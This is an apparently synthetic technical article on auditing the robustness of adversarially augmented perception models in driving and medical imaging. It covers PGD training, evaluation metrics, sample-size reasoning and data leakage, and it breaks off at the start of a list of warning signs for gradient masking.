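# Auditing the robustness of adversarially augmented perception models in autonomous driving and medical imaging

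## What adversarial augmentation is and why it changes what must be tested

A perception model turns sensor data into an estimate of what is there. In a car, the model might take a camera frame or a lidar sweep (a cloud of 3D points measured by a laser scanner) and return boxes around pedestrians, each with a confidence score. In a hospital, it might take a mammogram and return a probability of cancer (classification), or take a brain scan and mark which pixels belong to a tumour (segmentation). These models all learn from labelled examples, but in use they are exposed to conditions missing from those examples, such as sleet on the lens or a scanner from another manufacturer.

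Adversarial augmentation is one response to that problem. Developers use search or optimisation algorithms to alter examples so that they raise the model's error, then add them to the training data. They hope that a model trained on hard cases will handle hard cases on the road or in the clinic, and a robustness audit tests whether it does before anyone relies on it. Most of the evidence so far comes from research models, and very little comes from audited commercial products. Many of the research models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, sorted into ten categories.

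### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises an average. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. Over data drawn from a distribution $D$, training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The formula stays the same across tasks, but the loss changes. For a cancer classifier, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer. For a pedestrian detector, it also includes errors in the position of each bounding box, and for segmentation it sums errors over pixels.

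A model can do well on this average without using the cues that a person would use. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs until only fine detail remained, so faint that people could barely see it. Models trained and tested on those images still assigned more than half of them to the correct category in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Such cues work well on test images from the same source as the training images, but a little blur can remove them.

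Adversarial training places a second optimisation inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually $S$ contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$. A budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 equals about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Papers use both scales, so an auditor needs to know the norm and scale to interpret a reported $\epsilon$.

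The inner maximization attacks the model, and the outer minimization trains it to withstand the attack. Solving the inner problem exactly and finding a small enough maximum for a given image would prove that no permitted change to that image could fool the model. For networks of practical size, the usual training procedure only approximates the maximum, so it does not provide this guarantee. This is the first reason to test the trained model.

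### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and searched in seven steps of size 2. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. Take an image from the training set and add a small random change that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
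3. Project back into the budget: wherever a value now lies more than 8 from the original, pull it back to 8. A value that began at 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. Seven steps of 2 could otherwise carry it 14 away.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until all seven steps are done.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image, this time with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

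The search in steps 2 to 4 is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection, each move is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes out the weight update that follows, for a batch of $N$ images, a learning rate $\eta$ and the changes $\delta_i^*$ that the search found:

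$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big).$$

When the same image comes up again, the search restarts from a new random point using the model's updated weights, so the hard examples keep changing as the model improves.

Seven attack steps take much more computation than one. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves time by taking a single large step, but Mądry and colleagues found that training with it fails badly at large perturbation budgets, because the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that one step produces and PGD still fools it. They also found that small networks could not learn at all when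 trained against PGD and gave the same answer for every image.

Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Results were much better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but accuracy fell sharply once attacks slightly exceeded the budget used in training.

### The wider family

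Many developers want to lose less accuracy on ordinary images. The simplest way is to add the losses on the original and altered images, $L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the altered image counts.

Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method is based on splitting a model's error under attack into natural error, the share of cases the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. In their toy example, points lie on a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can flip every answer because every point is within $\epsilon$ of an edge. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but it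 has no boundary error because no attack can change its answers.

The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The second term compares the model's output on the original with its output on the altered copy. It needs no label, so unlabelled scans could also contribute to it. Increasing its weight, $1/\lambda$, makes the model more robust. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% adversarial accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. Models trained with TRADES can therefore differ considerably, so an auditor has to ask which weight was used.

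Other methods look for the worst case among changes that a camera or a technician might produce, instead of searching pixel by pixel. *MaxUp* (2020) makes several randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or rotating it, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. *AugMax* (2021) searches for a damaging combination of random augmentations, and the paper also describes a related method that generates adversarial snow and shadow.

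AugMix, from Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, chooses its alterations at random, so on its own it is ordinary augmentation. It matters here because developers combine it with adversarial training, as in RTDA, a method for medical images. AugMix sends an image through three chains of one to three simple operations such as rotation or translation, blends the three results with random weights, and then blends that mixture with the original. The blending keeps the picture recognisable where one long chain of operations would wreck it. Two such versions go to the model along with the original, and a consistency loss penalises disagreement among the three predictions $p_1, p_2, p_3$. With $M$ for their average, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

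$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_3\|M]\big),$$

where KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is zero when the three predictions agree. A model that gives a mammogram an 80% chance of cancer and a slightly rotated copy 30% pays for the difference.

Lidar needs another approach, because a laser point can only lie somewhere along the beam that measured it. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023) freezes a trained model and places a grid of small arrows around each car, each pushing the points near it. It adjusts the arrows until the frozen model loses confidence in the car or assigns its points to the wrong class. Points can move only along the sensor's line of sight, the arrows have a maximum length, and neighbouring points move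 together so that surfaces stay smooth. It uses the same arrows for every car seen from a similar angle. It then trains a new model, deforming one randomly chosen object in each scene. The paper reports substantially better results on vehicles unlike those in the training set, including old and damaged cars in a synthetic dataset built for the study. These deformations stay fixed while the new model learns, unlike the examples in PGD training, so they reflect the older model's weaknesses.

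### What can differ between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. An attack is a difference chosen to cause an error. Attackers can manipulate the physical world instead of editing an image file. Lehner and colleagues cite work in which researchers used a spoofing device to insert false lidar points, and other work in which they 3D-printed objects to fool detectors that combine lidar with a camera.

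Corruptions such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise and compression degrade the data independently of the model, but they still do a lot of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an increase in modern classifiers' error from 22% on the usual ImageNet test images to 64% on corrupted versions of them.

A change of source means new equipment or new procedures. In medical imaging this is usually called acquisition shift, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines as the result of different scanners or imaging protocols. Labels can change with the source too. If one hospital's radiologists grade a lesion more severely than another's, the same image has a different correct label at each hospital. Image augmentation can't fix this, so someone has to reconcile the labels.

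A change of population alters who or what is in front of the sensor. Cars differ in size between Germany and the United States, and patients differ in age, ancestry and other illnesses. Sometimes only the frequency of the disease changes. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared three sources. Of the test cases, 36 of 78 from Duke University were malignant, 27 of 103 from Emory University, and 447 of 449 from a third collection, iCAD. Suppose a model flags 90% of malignant masses and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones at every site. About 89% of its flags would be correct at Duke's rate of malignancy and about 76% at Emory's, even though its error rates for malignant and benign masses are the same at both sites.

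These changes tend to occur together, since a new hospital brings its own machines, patients and readers. The breast-mass study judged that all five shift types in a standard medical taxonomy applied to its three sources. Some are also easy to miss. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated several shifts and found that performance dropped considerably on patients with additional illnesses and on poor-quality images. It argues that clinics may not routinely assess either attribute.

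### The basic measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cases, from the same source as the training data, that the model gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right after a stated attack has altered each case within a stated budget:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{*}) = y_i\big).$$

The $\delta_i^*$ in this formula is only the change that one attack found. A better attack may find a more damaging change, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack. With the same weights and perturbation budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

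Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a model makes. On the iCAD cases, a program that called every mass malignant would be 99.6% accurate. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. This program would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

A pedestrian detector needs a different measure because it can draw any number of boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a real pedestrian's box, divided by the combined area of the two, meets a set threshold. The boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of real pedestrians found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against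 recall. It summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car in traffic uses only one, so an auditor also wants the number of pedestrians missed at that threshold.

The remaining two measures concern probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

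Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a calibrated classifier should be correct on 70% of the examples to which it assigns 70% confidence. To compute the error, an auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

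Suppose a model gives two of five scans a 0.9 probability of cancer, and both patients have it. It gives the other three 0.6, and one of those patients has it. The squared differences between probability and outcome are 0.01 twice, 0.16 once and 0.36 twice. They total 0.90, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.18. Expected calibration error instead groups the scans by predicted probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its patients who have cancer. The difference is 0.1 for the first group (0.9 against 1) and about 0.27 for the second (0.6 against one third). Weighted by each group's share of the scans, two fifths and three fifths, these differences give an expected calibration error of 0.20.

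A model that predicts a 0.6 probability of cancer for every patient has a calibration error of zero, because three of the five patients have cancer. Its Brier score is 0.24, higher than the first model's, because it cannot tell one patient from another. Lower is better for both measures, so this model is better than the first on calibration error but worse on Brier score.

### Why the training result cannot stand in for an audit

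Adversarial training is designed to lower the loss only over the set $S$. Thick fog can shift most pixels in a frame by far more than 8 units, which puts the frame outside $S$. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies fifteen corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Averaged over four network designs, the error was 29.0% after standard training, 27.2% after adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training even makes some corruptions harder to handle. Yin and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy under the most severe contrast change fell from 85.66% to 55.29% after adversarial training.

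A corruption benchmark may be a poor test of a model trained on ordinary distortions, because the benchmark may resemble the augmentations. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations such as contrast and brightness from AugMix because the test contained them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that removing shared operations may not be enough. They trained models without any motion blur and tested them on motion blur. Models trained with geometric augmentations did much better than the baseline, and colour augmentations brought no gain. The geometric augmentations helped because overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

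They measured the resemblance by recording how each distortion moved images in a neural network's feature space, then taking the distance from each corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Across 512 augmentation schemes, smaller distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They then built new corruptions that lay far from the familiar ones. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, though some still beat the baseline. Some of the progress may therefore be real, but a good score on the standard suite cannot show how much of it carries over to unfamiliar corruptions.

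The same problem can occur in medical work. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested robustness to contrast shifts that four of their seven training methods had already used as augmentation. Even a small overlap can cause this problem. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise's share of the mixture was almost zero. To interpret a fog score, an auditor therefore needs the complete list of training augmentations, including those applied to only a few images.

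## Fixing the conditions of use and reading the training record

Before running any test, an auditor writes down where the model will be used, which of its errors do harm, which model to compare it with and what result counts as a pass. The auditor then reads the developer's training record to see which good results the training made likely. The auditor sets the criteria before testing because a large set of results nearly always contains something flattering, and anyone who picks the pass mark afterwards can pick one that the model has already met.

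### What to write down first

The operating conditions have to be specific enough for someone to decide whether a given frame or scan falls inside them. For a driving model, that means "roads with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, visibility down to 100 metres, this camera at this height" rather than "city driving in bad weather". For a mammography model, it means giving the women's ages, the makes of scanner, whether the women came for routine screening or because of a lump, and who reads the output. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a canine lymphoma detector trained on samples from a referral centre and then sold to rural practices, where the equipment, the staff and the frequency of the disease all differ. The paper recommends test data that represent the intended patients and were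 collected separately from the development data, for instance at a later date.

The auditor next lists the possible errors and assigns each a severity. Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead in the car's lane is far worse than missing one behind a fence, although average precision counts them alike. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there can make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. In the clinic, a missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm brings a healthy woman back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. More severe errors need stricter pass marks. Every limit on misses also needs a limit on false alarms at the same confidence threshold, since a model could otherwise meet the first limit by flagging everything.

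An audit should set a separate pass mark for each slice, meaning a subset of cases that share a property. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, and 90% of the test pedestrians appear in daylight. Its overall miss rate is 1.25%, so it would meet an overall pass mark of 2% despite missing 8% of pedestrians at night.

The comparison model should have the same architecture and training data as the audited model and lack only the augmentation. In *Training-only ultrasound-specific augmentation for ovarian tumor segmentation*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three network designs to outline ovarian tumours, each with and without extra augmentation. They scored them by Dice, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. On an unfamiliar type of ultrasound, the augmentation raised Residual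 U-Net's score from 0.468 to 0.476, a gain of 0.008. Comparing the augmented Residual U-Net with the unaugmented Attention U-Net, which scored 0.429, would put the gain at 0.047.

### How many cases a pass mark needs

Suppose the pass mark is a miss rate below 1%, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that the model meets it. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ cases without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. A model exactly at the limit should have no more than a 5% chance of doing so:

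$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The test therefore needs 299 cases of cancer and no misses, because a miss is possible only when cancer is present. If 6 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, finding 299 cases takes about 50,000 mammograms.

A zero-miss test needs the fewest cases to support the claim, but good models often fail it. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 473 cases and that model's chance of passing to 32%. The auditor has to choose the rule before testing, because adding cases after a miss until the tally looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

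The chance of passing at least one bad slice grows with the number of slices tested. If twenty slices are each exactly at the 1% limit and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad slice, one of them will pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.25% for each. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0025 in the formula gives 597 cases per slice, or 11,940 in all if no case belongs to two slices.

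The auditor needs this correction when a developer may release the model for whichever slices passed. If every slice must pass before release, a model with one bad slice must still get that slice past its own test, so 299 cases per slice already limit the chance of a wrong release to 5%. With or without the correction, the zero-miss rule becomes very hard to meet. A model that misses only 0.1% of cases in every slice would miss about twelve of the 11,940 cases on average, and its chance of missing none is less than 1 in 100,000. For this many slices, a larger test that tolerates a few misses is more sensible.

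Small differences between two models also take many cases to establish. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference. Among classification papers that used a test set, the median size was 500 images and the median difference in accuracy was 0.01, or five images in 500. Such a difference could arise if only the new model was right on 25 images and only the old one was right on 20. If the two models were equally accurate, the new one would still win at least 25 of those 45 images by chance more than a quarter of the time. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a gain of 0.01 takes a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. This figure is approximate because they had no access to the papers' raw results and used other datasets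 to estimate how often two models are right about the same image. Their main finding, that most of the classification papers ran a high risk of a false claim, held when they varied that estimate.

### Why frames and repeated scans do not count separately

The formula multiplies 0.99 by itself once for every case, which is correct only if a miss on one case doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Video frames don't meet this condition. A pedestrian who takes five seconds to cross in front of a camera running at 20 frames per second appears in 100 frames, and a detector that misses her dark coat in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Her 100 frames therefore count as one case toward the pass mark, and the auditor has to define what counts as missing her, for instance not detecting her before the last moment when braking would help.

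Repeated scans of one patient have the same problem. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on images of the same patient. Wiedemann, de Korte-de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-BLUeS*, collected 31,746 frames of lung ultrasound from 63 patients, about 504 frames each. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those frames would be worth about 126 independent cases, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 the number falls to 63. Only 33 of the patients had COVID-19. A model that caught all 33 would have shown, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 8.7%, which is a long way from 1%.

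### When test patients are also in the training data

Related images cause a bigger problem when they are split between the training and test sets. Researchers call this data leakage, meaning that the model is trained on information it would not have in use. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured it by training three networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from 2D slices of 3D brain scans. They split the data in two ways, one keeping all of a person's slices in the same set and the other shuffling slices regardless of whose they were.

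On scans from 200 people in an Alzheimer's collection, splitting the training and test data by person gave 66–69% accuracy, while splitting by slice gave 94–99%. With only 34 people, accuracy fell to 54–57% when split by person but stayed at about 99% when split by slice. When each of the 200 people was given a random label, so that there was nothing to learn about disease, splitting by person gave roughly 50%, as expected, but splitting by slice still gave 94–96%. This is probably because neighbouring slices of one brain look so alike that the networks could match a test slice to a person in the training set and reproduce that person's label.

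The inflation can be smaller. *Deep Learning Supplants Visual Analysis by Experienced Operators*, a study of heart MRI, reports almost 10 percentage points, which is still larger than most of the gains claimed in augmentation papers.

Leaky splits are also common. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography* covers 39 papers on imaging inside the heart's arteries, of which only 16 split their data by patient and 7 split it by single frame. Some public datasets come with leaky splits. According to *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, one version of a popular collection of retinal scans had a 92% overlap between its training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines brain-tumour collections built partly from 3,064 slices of 233 patients. In one of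 them, 201 of the 1,600 test images could be traced to their source, and 192 of those had another slice of the same patient in the training set; the figure for the other 1,399 is unknown.

An auditor with patient identifiers can measure the effect directly by training the same model on both kinds of split. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) does this on the same 3,064 images, keeping the number of images and the class counts equal in each fold. It cautions that the difference is not purely an effect of patient identity, because rearranging the images also changes the content of the training and test sets.

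Augmentation can also leak test data into training. If developers augment the data before splitting it, which Yagis and colleagues call a late split, an altered copy of a test image can end up in the training set. Adversarial augmentation needs extra care because some methods use a second model to find the alterations. For example, the lidar method of Lehner and colleagues uses a frozen model to fit its deformations to cars, and those cars must all come from the training drives. Driving data should be split by drive and preferably also by place, because two drives down one street show the same buildings and often the same parked cars.

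### What to look for in the training record

A usable record lets someone else repeat the training. For an adversarially augmented model, the auditor looks for:

- the training attack, with its number of steps, step size and starting point, so that the tests can include attacks the model has not practised against;
- the perturbation budget, with its norm and pixel scale;
- every augmentation, with its range of severities and how often the developers applied it;
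- the data split, ideally as lists of patient or drive identifiers, and whether augmentation came before or after it;
- the random seeds and the number of training runs, including any that the developers discarded;
- how the developers chose the settings, on which data and from how many alternatives.

The last two entries are easy to overlook. Pacholec and colleagues name random starting weights as one reason results in this field are hard to repeat. A developer who trains ten times and keeps the run with the best test score has used the test set for training, even if the training data contained no test images.

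### A worked example: RTDA

Robust training with data augmentation, or RTDA, is the method that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose for medical images. Its objective combines an attack with the consistency penalty from AugMix:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(g(x)),\, f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big].$$

For each image $x$, seven steps of PGD find a damaging change $\delta^*$, and the function $g$ makes a randomly augmented copy. The first term of the loss trains the model to classify the attacked image correctly. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the AugMix penalty with the attacked image in place of one of the two augmented copies. Neither term directly compares the prediction for the original image with the label, so the model learns to label ordinary scans only because the penalty brings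 the prediction for the original image closer to those for the attacked and augmented images.

They compared seven methods: RTDA, standard training, adversarial training, AugMix, AdvL, DataAug and RobustAugMix. AdvL adds the losses on the original and attacked images. DataAug does the same with a contrast-shifted image in place of the attacked one. RobustAugMix has the same penalty as RTDA but computes the classification loss on the original image. All the methods used the same architecture on each dataset, with training settings the researchers had tuned for the standard model. This is close to the matched comparison an auditor wants. Any bias would favour standard training, which makes RTDA's gains over it easier to believe.

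| Dataset | Training budget | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Brier score under contrast shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: 6,432 images, three classes | 2 | Adversarial training beats RTDA by 3–5% at larger budgets; RTDA beats DataAug, AugMix and RobustAugMix | DataAug and AugMix do best; RTDA stays low |
| Mammograms: 9,173 images, two classes | 0.15 | RTDA leads up to a budget of 8, then falls below 40% with the rest | Only DataAug beats RTDA |
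| Lung ultrasound: 3,119 frames, three classes | 0.3 | RTDA never beats adversarial training but stays above 70%; RobustAugMix drops to about 30% | AugMix and RobustAugMix beat RTDA |

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that RTDA balances the two kinds of robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy on X-rays and mammograms and a small loss on ultrasound. They left DataAug and AdvL out of the ultrasound results because both overfitted.

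The training record affects how to interpret the last column, because DataAug, AugMix, RobustAugMix and RTDA were all trained on the contrast shifts used in the test. For ultrasound, the researchers added a low-contrast copy to the consistency penalty because the test would include low contrast. RTDA's advantage over standard and adversarial training under these shifts therefore mostly reflects this training. A fairer comparison is with the other three methods trained on the same shifts, and on every dataset at least one of them outperformed RTDA. The results support the narrower claim that RTDA sacrifices some performance under familiar contrast changes for much better resistance to PGD. Its performance on an unfamiliar scanner remains unknown.

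The attack column has a similar limit, because the test attack was the training attack run for 20 steps instead of seven. A model can withstand PGD but fail against the stronger attack suites covered in the next section.

The budgets are even harder to interpret, because they differ by dataset and the paper gives neither the norm nor the pixel scale for the experiments. For example, the budget of 8 on a mammogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels could limit the change to each pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, which would let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels. It could instead limit the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) on a scale of 0 to 1. An attack spread evenly over a single-channel image would then change each pixel by only 2 grey levels, but an attack concentrated on a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a small lesion in the image, could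 change each pixel there by 64.

If the three training budgets are Euclidean distances, they equal about 2.3 grey levels per pixel for X-rays, 0.3 for ultrasound and 0.04 for mammograms. The X-ray models would then have trained against changes about sixty times as large as those used for the mammogram models. The researchers chose the X-ray and ultrasound budgets by finding where the standard model's accuracy began to fall, and followed an earlier study's approach for the small mammogram budget. Neither choice is based on what a real attacker could do to a hospital's images, which should determine an audit's budget.

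They were surprised that training at a budget of 0.15 protected the mammogram models at much larger budgets, and that even the standard model stayed above 50% accuracy up to a budget of 5. They suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but the attack may also have been too weak. Staying above 50% is a modest result, because guessing between two classes would score 50% on a balanced test set.

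The ultrasound data may have leaked between the training and test sets. The 3,119 frames come from 195 videos, an average of 16 per video, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report an 80/20 split without stating whether they kept each video's frames together. If they shuffled individual frames, nearly every test frame had neighbours from its own video in the training set, and the accuracy above 70% under attack could partly reflect recognition of the video. An auditor with the list of training files could check this in minutes.

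In *Accelerating COVID-19 Differential Diagnosis with Explainable Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2020), the dataset's creators, Born, Wiedemann and colleagues, had already shown how to avoid the problem. Using an earlier version of the dataset, they sampled three frames per second, kept all the frames of a video in one fold, and reached about 90% accuracy per frame. Keeping each video in one fold may still not separate patients, because most of the videos came from public websites with little or no information about who was in them.

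Some of the same researchers later tested models on new patients in the COVID-BLUeS study. Models trained on other datasets identified COVID-19 with 65% accuracy, and retraining on the new data raised this to at most 79%. The task was harder because the patients without COVID-19 also had symptoms and many had other lung diseases, whereas the sick patients in the public videos all had visible signs of disease. Wiedemann and colleagues nonetheless think random splitting of frames is the most likely reason other groups had reported unrealistically high results on lung ultrasound, some above 98%.

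### A fuller record with a smaller gain

Wang and colleagues used random augmentation, so their training record includes no attack, but it covers most of the other entries. They used 697 conventional ultrasound images for training, 123 for validation and 382 for testing. They also tested on 170 contrast-enhanced images, in which an injected agent makes blood flow visible. They trained both the augmented model and its comparison model with random flips and changes in brightness and contrast. For the augmented model, they added gamma changes (a non-linear form of brightening or darkening) between 0.75 and 1.35, blur with a radius of 0.2 to 1.1 pixels, and two kinds of weak noise, each with a stated probability. They did not use the contrast-enhanced images to set these ranges, and they fixed the random seed at 42.

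They also state that they could not guarantee patient separation, because the public dataset has no verified patient identifiers. They searched for duplicates instead and found no identical images. There were 144 near-duplicates, but none lay on opposite sides of the split between development and test data. The search rules out repeated images but can't detect two different views of one woman's tumour, which would be a more serious leak.

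On the contrast-enhanced images, the augmentation raised Dice by an average of 0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0167). It improved 62.9% of cases and worsened the rest. The share of cases with a Dice below 0.5 fell from 55.9% to 51.8%, so the model still did badly on more than half of them. On conventional images, Dice fell from 0.750 to 0.745.

The training record also shows that the gain is fragile. When the researchers repeated the comparison across five different splits of the development images, augmentation clearly helped in three, made almost no difference in one and slightly hurt in the other. Noise alone lowered Dice on the contrast-enhanced images by 0.039. Blur alone did about as well as the full combination and improved calibration more, but it made the worst outline errors larger. Wang and colleagues explain their preference for the combination partly by these test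 results, so an auditor would ask whether they chose it before or after seeing the results.

Another checkpoint of the Residual U-Net with the combined augmentation, used in a separate experiment, scored 0.458 on the same contrast-enhanced images. That is 0.018 below the headline result and also below the score of the model without the augmentation. Because the two checkpoints differ by more than twice the claimed gain, a single training run cannot establish that gain. The auditor should ask for several runs of both the augmented model and its comparison model, each from a different seed, and judge the gain against the spread between runs.

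## Testing whether the claimed adversarial robustness is real

A measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true adversarial accuracy, so the auditor tries to lower the developer's figure. The auditor starts with the check that takes the least work, reproducing the developer's result, then runs a stronger standard attack suite, writes attacks adapted to the defence, and finally changes the norm, the budget and the type of attack.

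The auditor should have the model's weights in order to run white-box attacks, which use them. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguishes these from grey-box attacks, where the attacker trains a substitute model, and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Real attackers may have less access, but an auditor with the weights can also run every attack that works without them.

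### Reproducing the developer's figure

The auditor first runs the developer's own attack on the same weights and images. The result should closely match the one the developer reported, with small differences from random starting points. If the developer tested a different sample, a score near 50% has a margin of about 3 percentage points on 1,000 images and 10 on 100, at 95% confidence. A larger gap usually comes from a set-up mistake, such as applying the perturbation budget on the wrong pixel scale.

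Evaluators make these mistakes too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an error in an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Each stage of their attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some changes were ten times the permitted size. They now save the altered images to disk and use a separate script to test them on the original model. Auditors can do the same and have that script check the budget as well.

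Auditors who reproduce a robustness result should also establish which part of the training produced it. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) retested five augmentation methods, including MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories, the methods improved adversarial robustness only when combined with classical augmentation such as flips and rotations, and could reduce it when used alone. The share of images augmented also affected robustness, although most earlier papers had tried only one setting.

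### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD searches for damaging changes by following the gradient of the loss. In gradient masking, the gradient gives no useful direction, so PGD makes little progress and the model looks robust even though damaging changes exist within the budget.

Gradient masking can occur without any change in the model's answers. Suppose the correct label's raw score leads each of the others by 20, which gives each of them a probability of about two in a billion. Multiplying all the scores by ten keeps the ranking but shrinks those probabilities below what a 32-bit number can represent. The computed gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Rounding inside the model can also flatten the gradient, and random processing can change its direction on every run.

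Several results should make an auditor suspicious:

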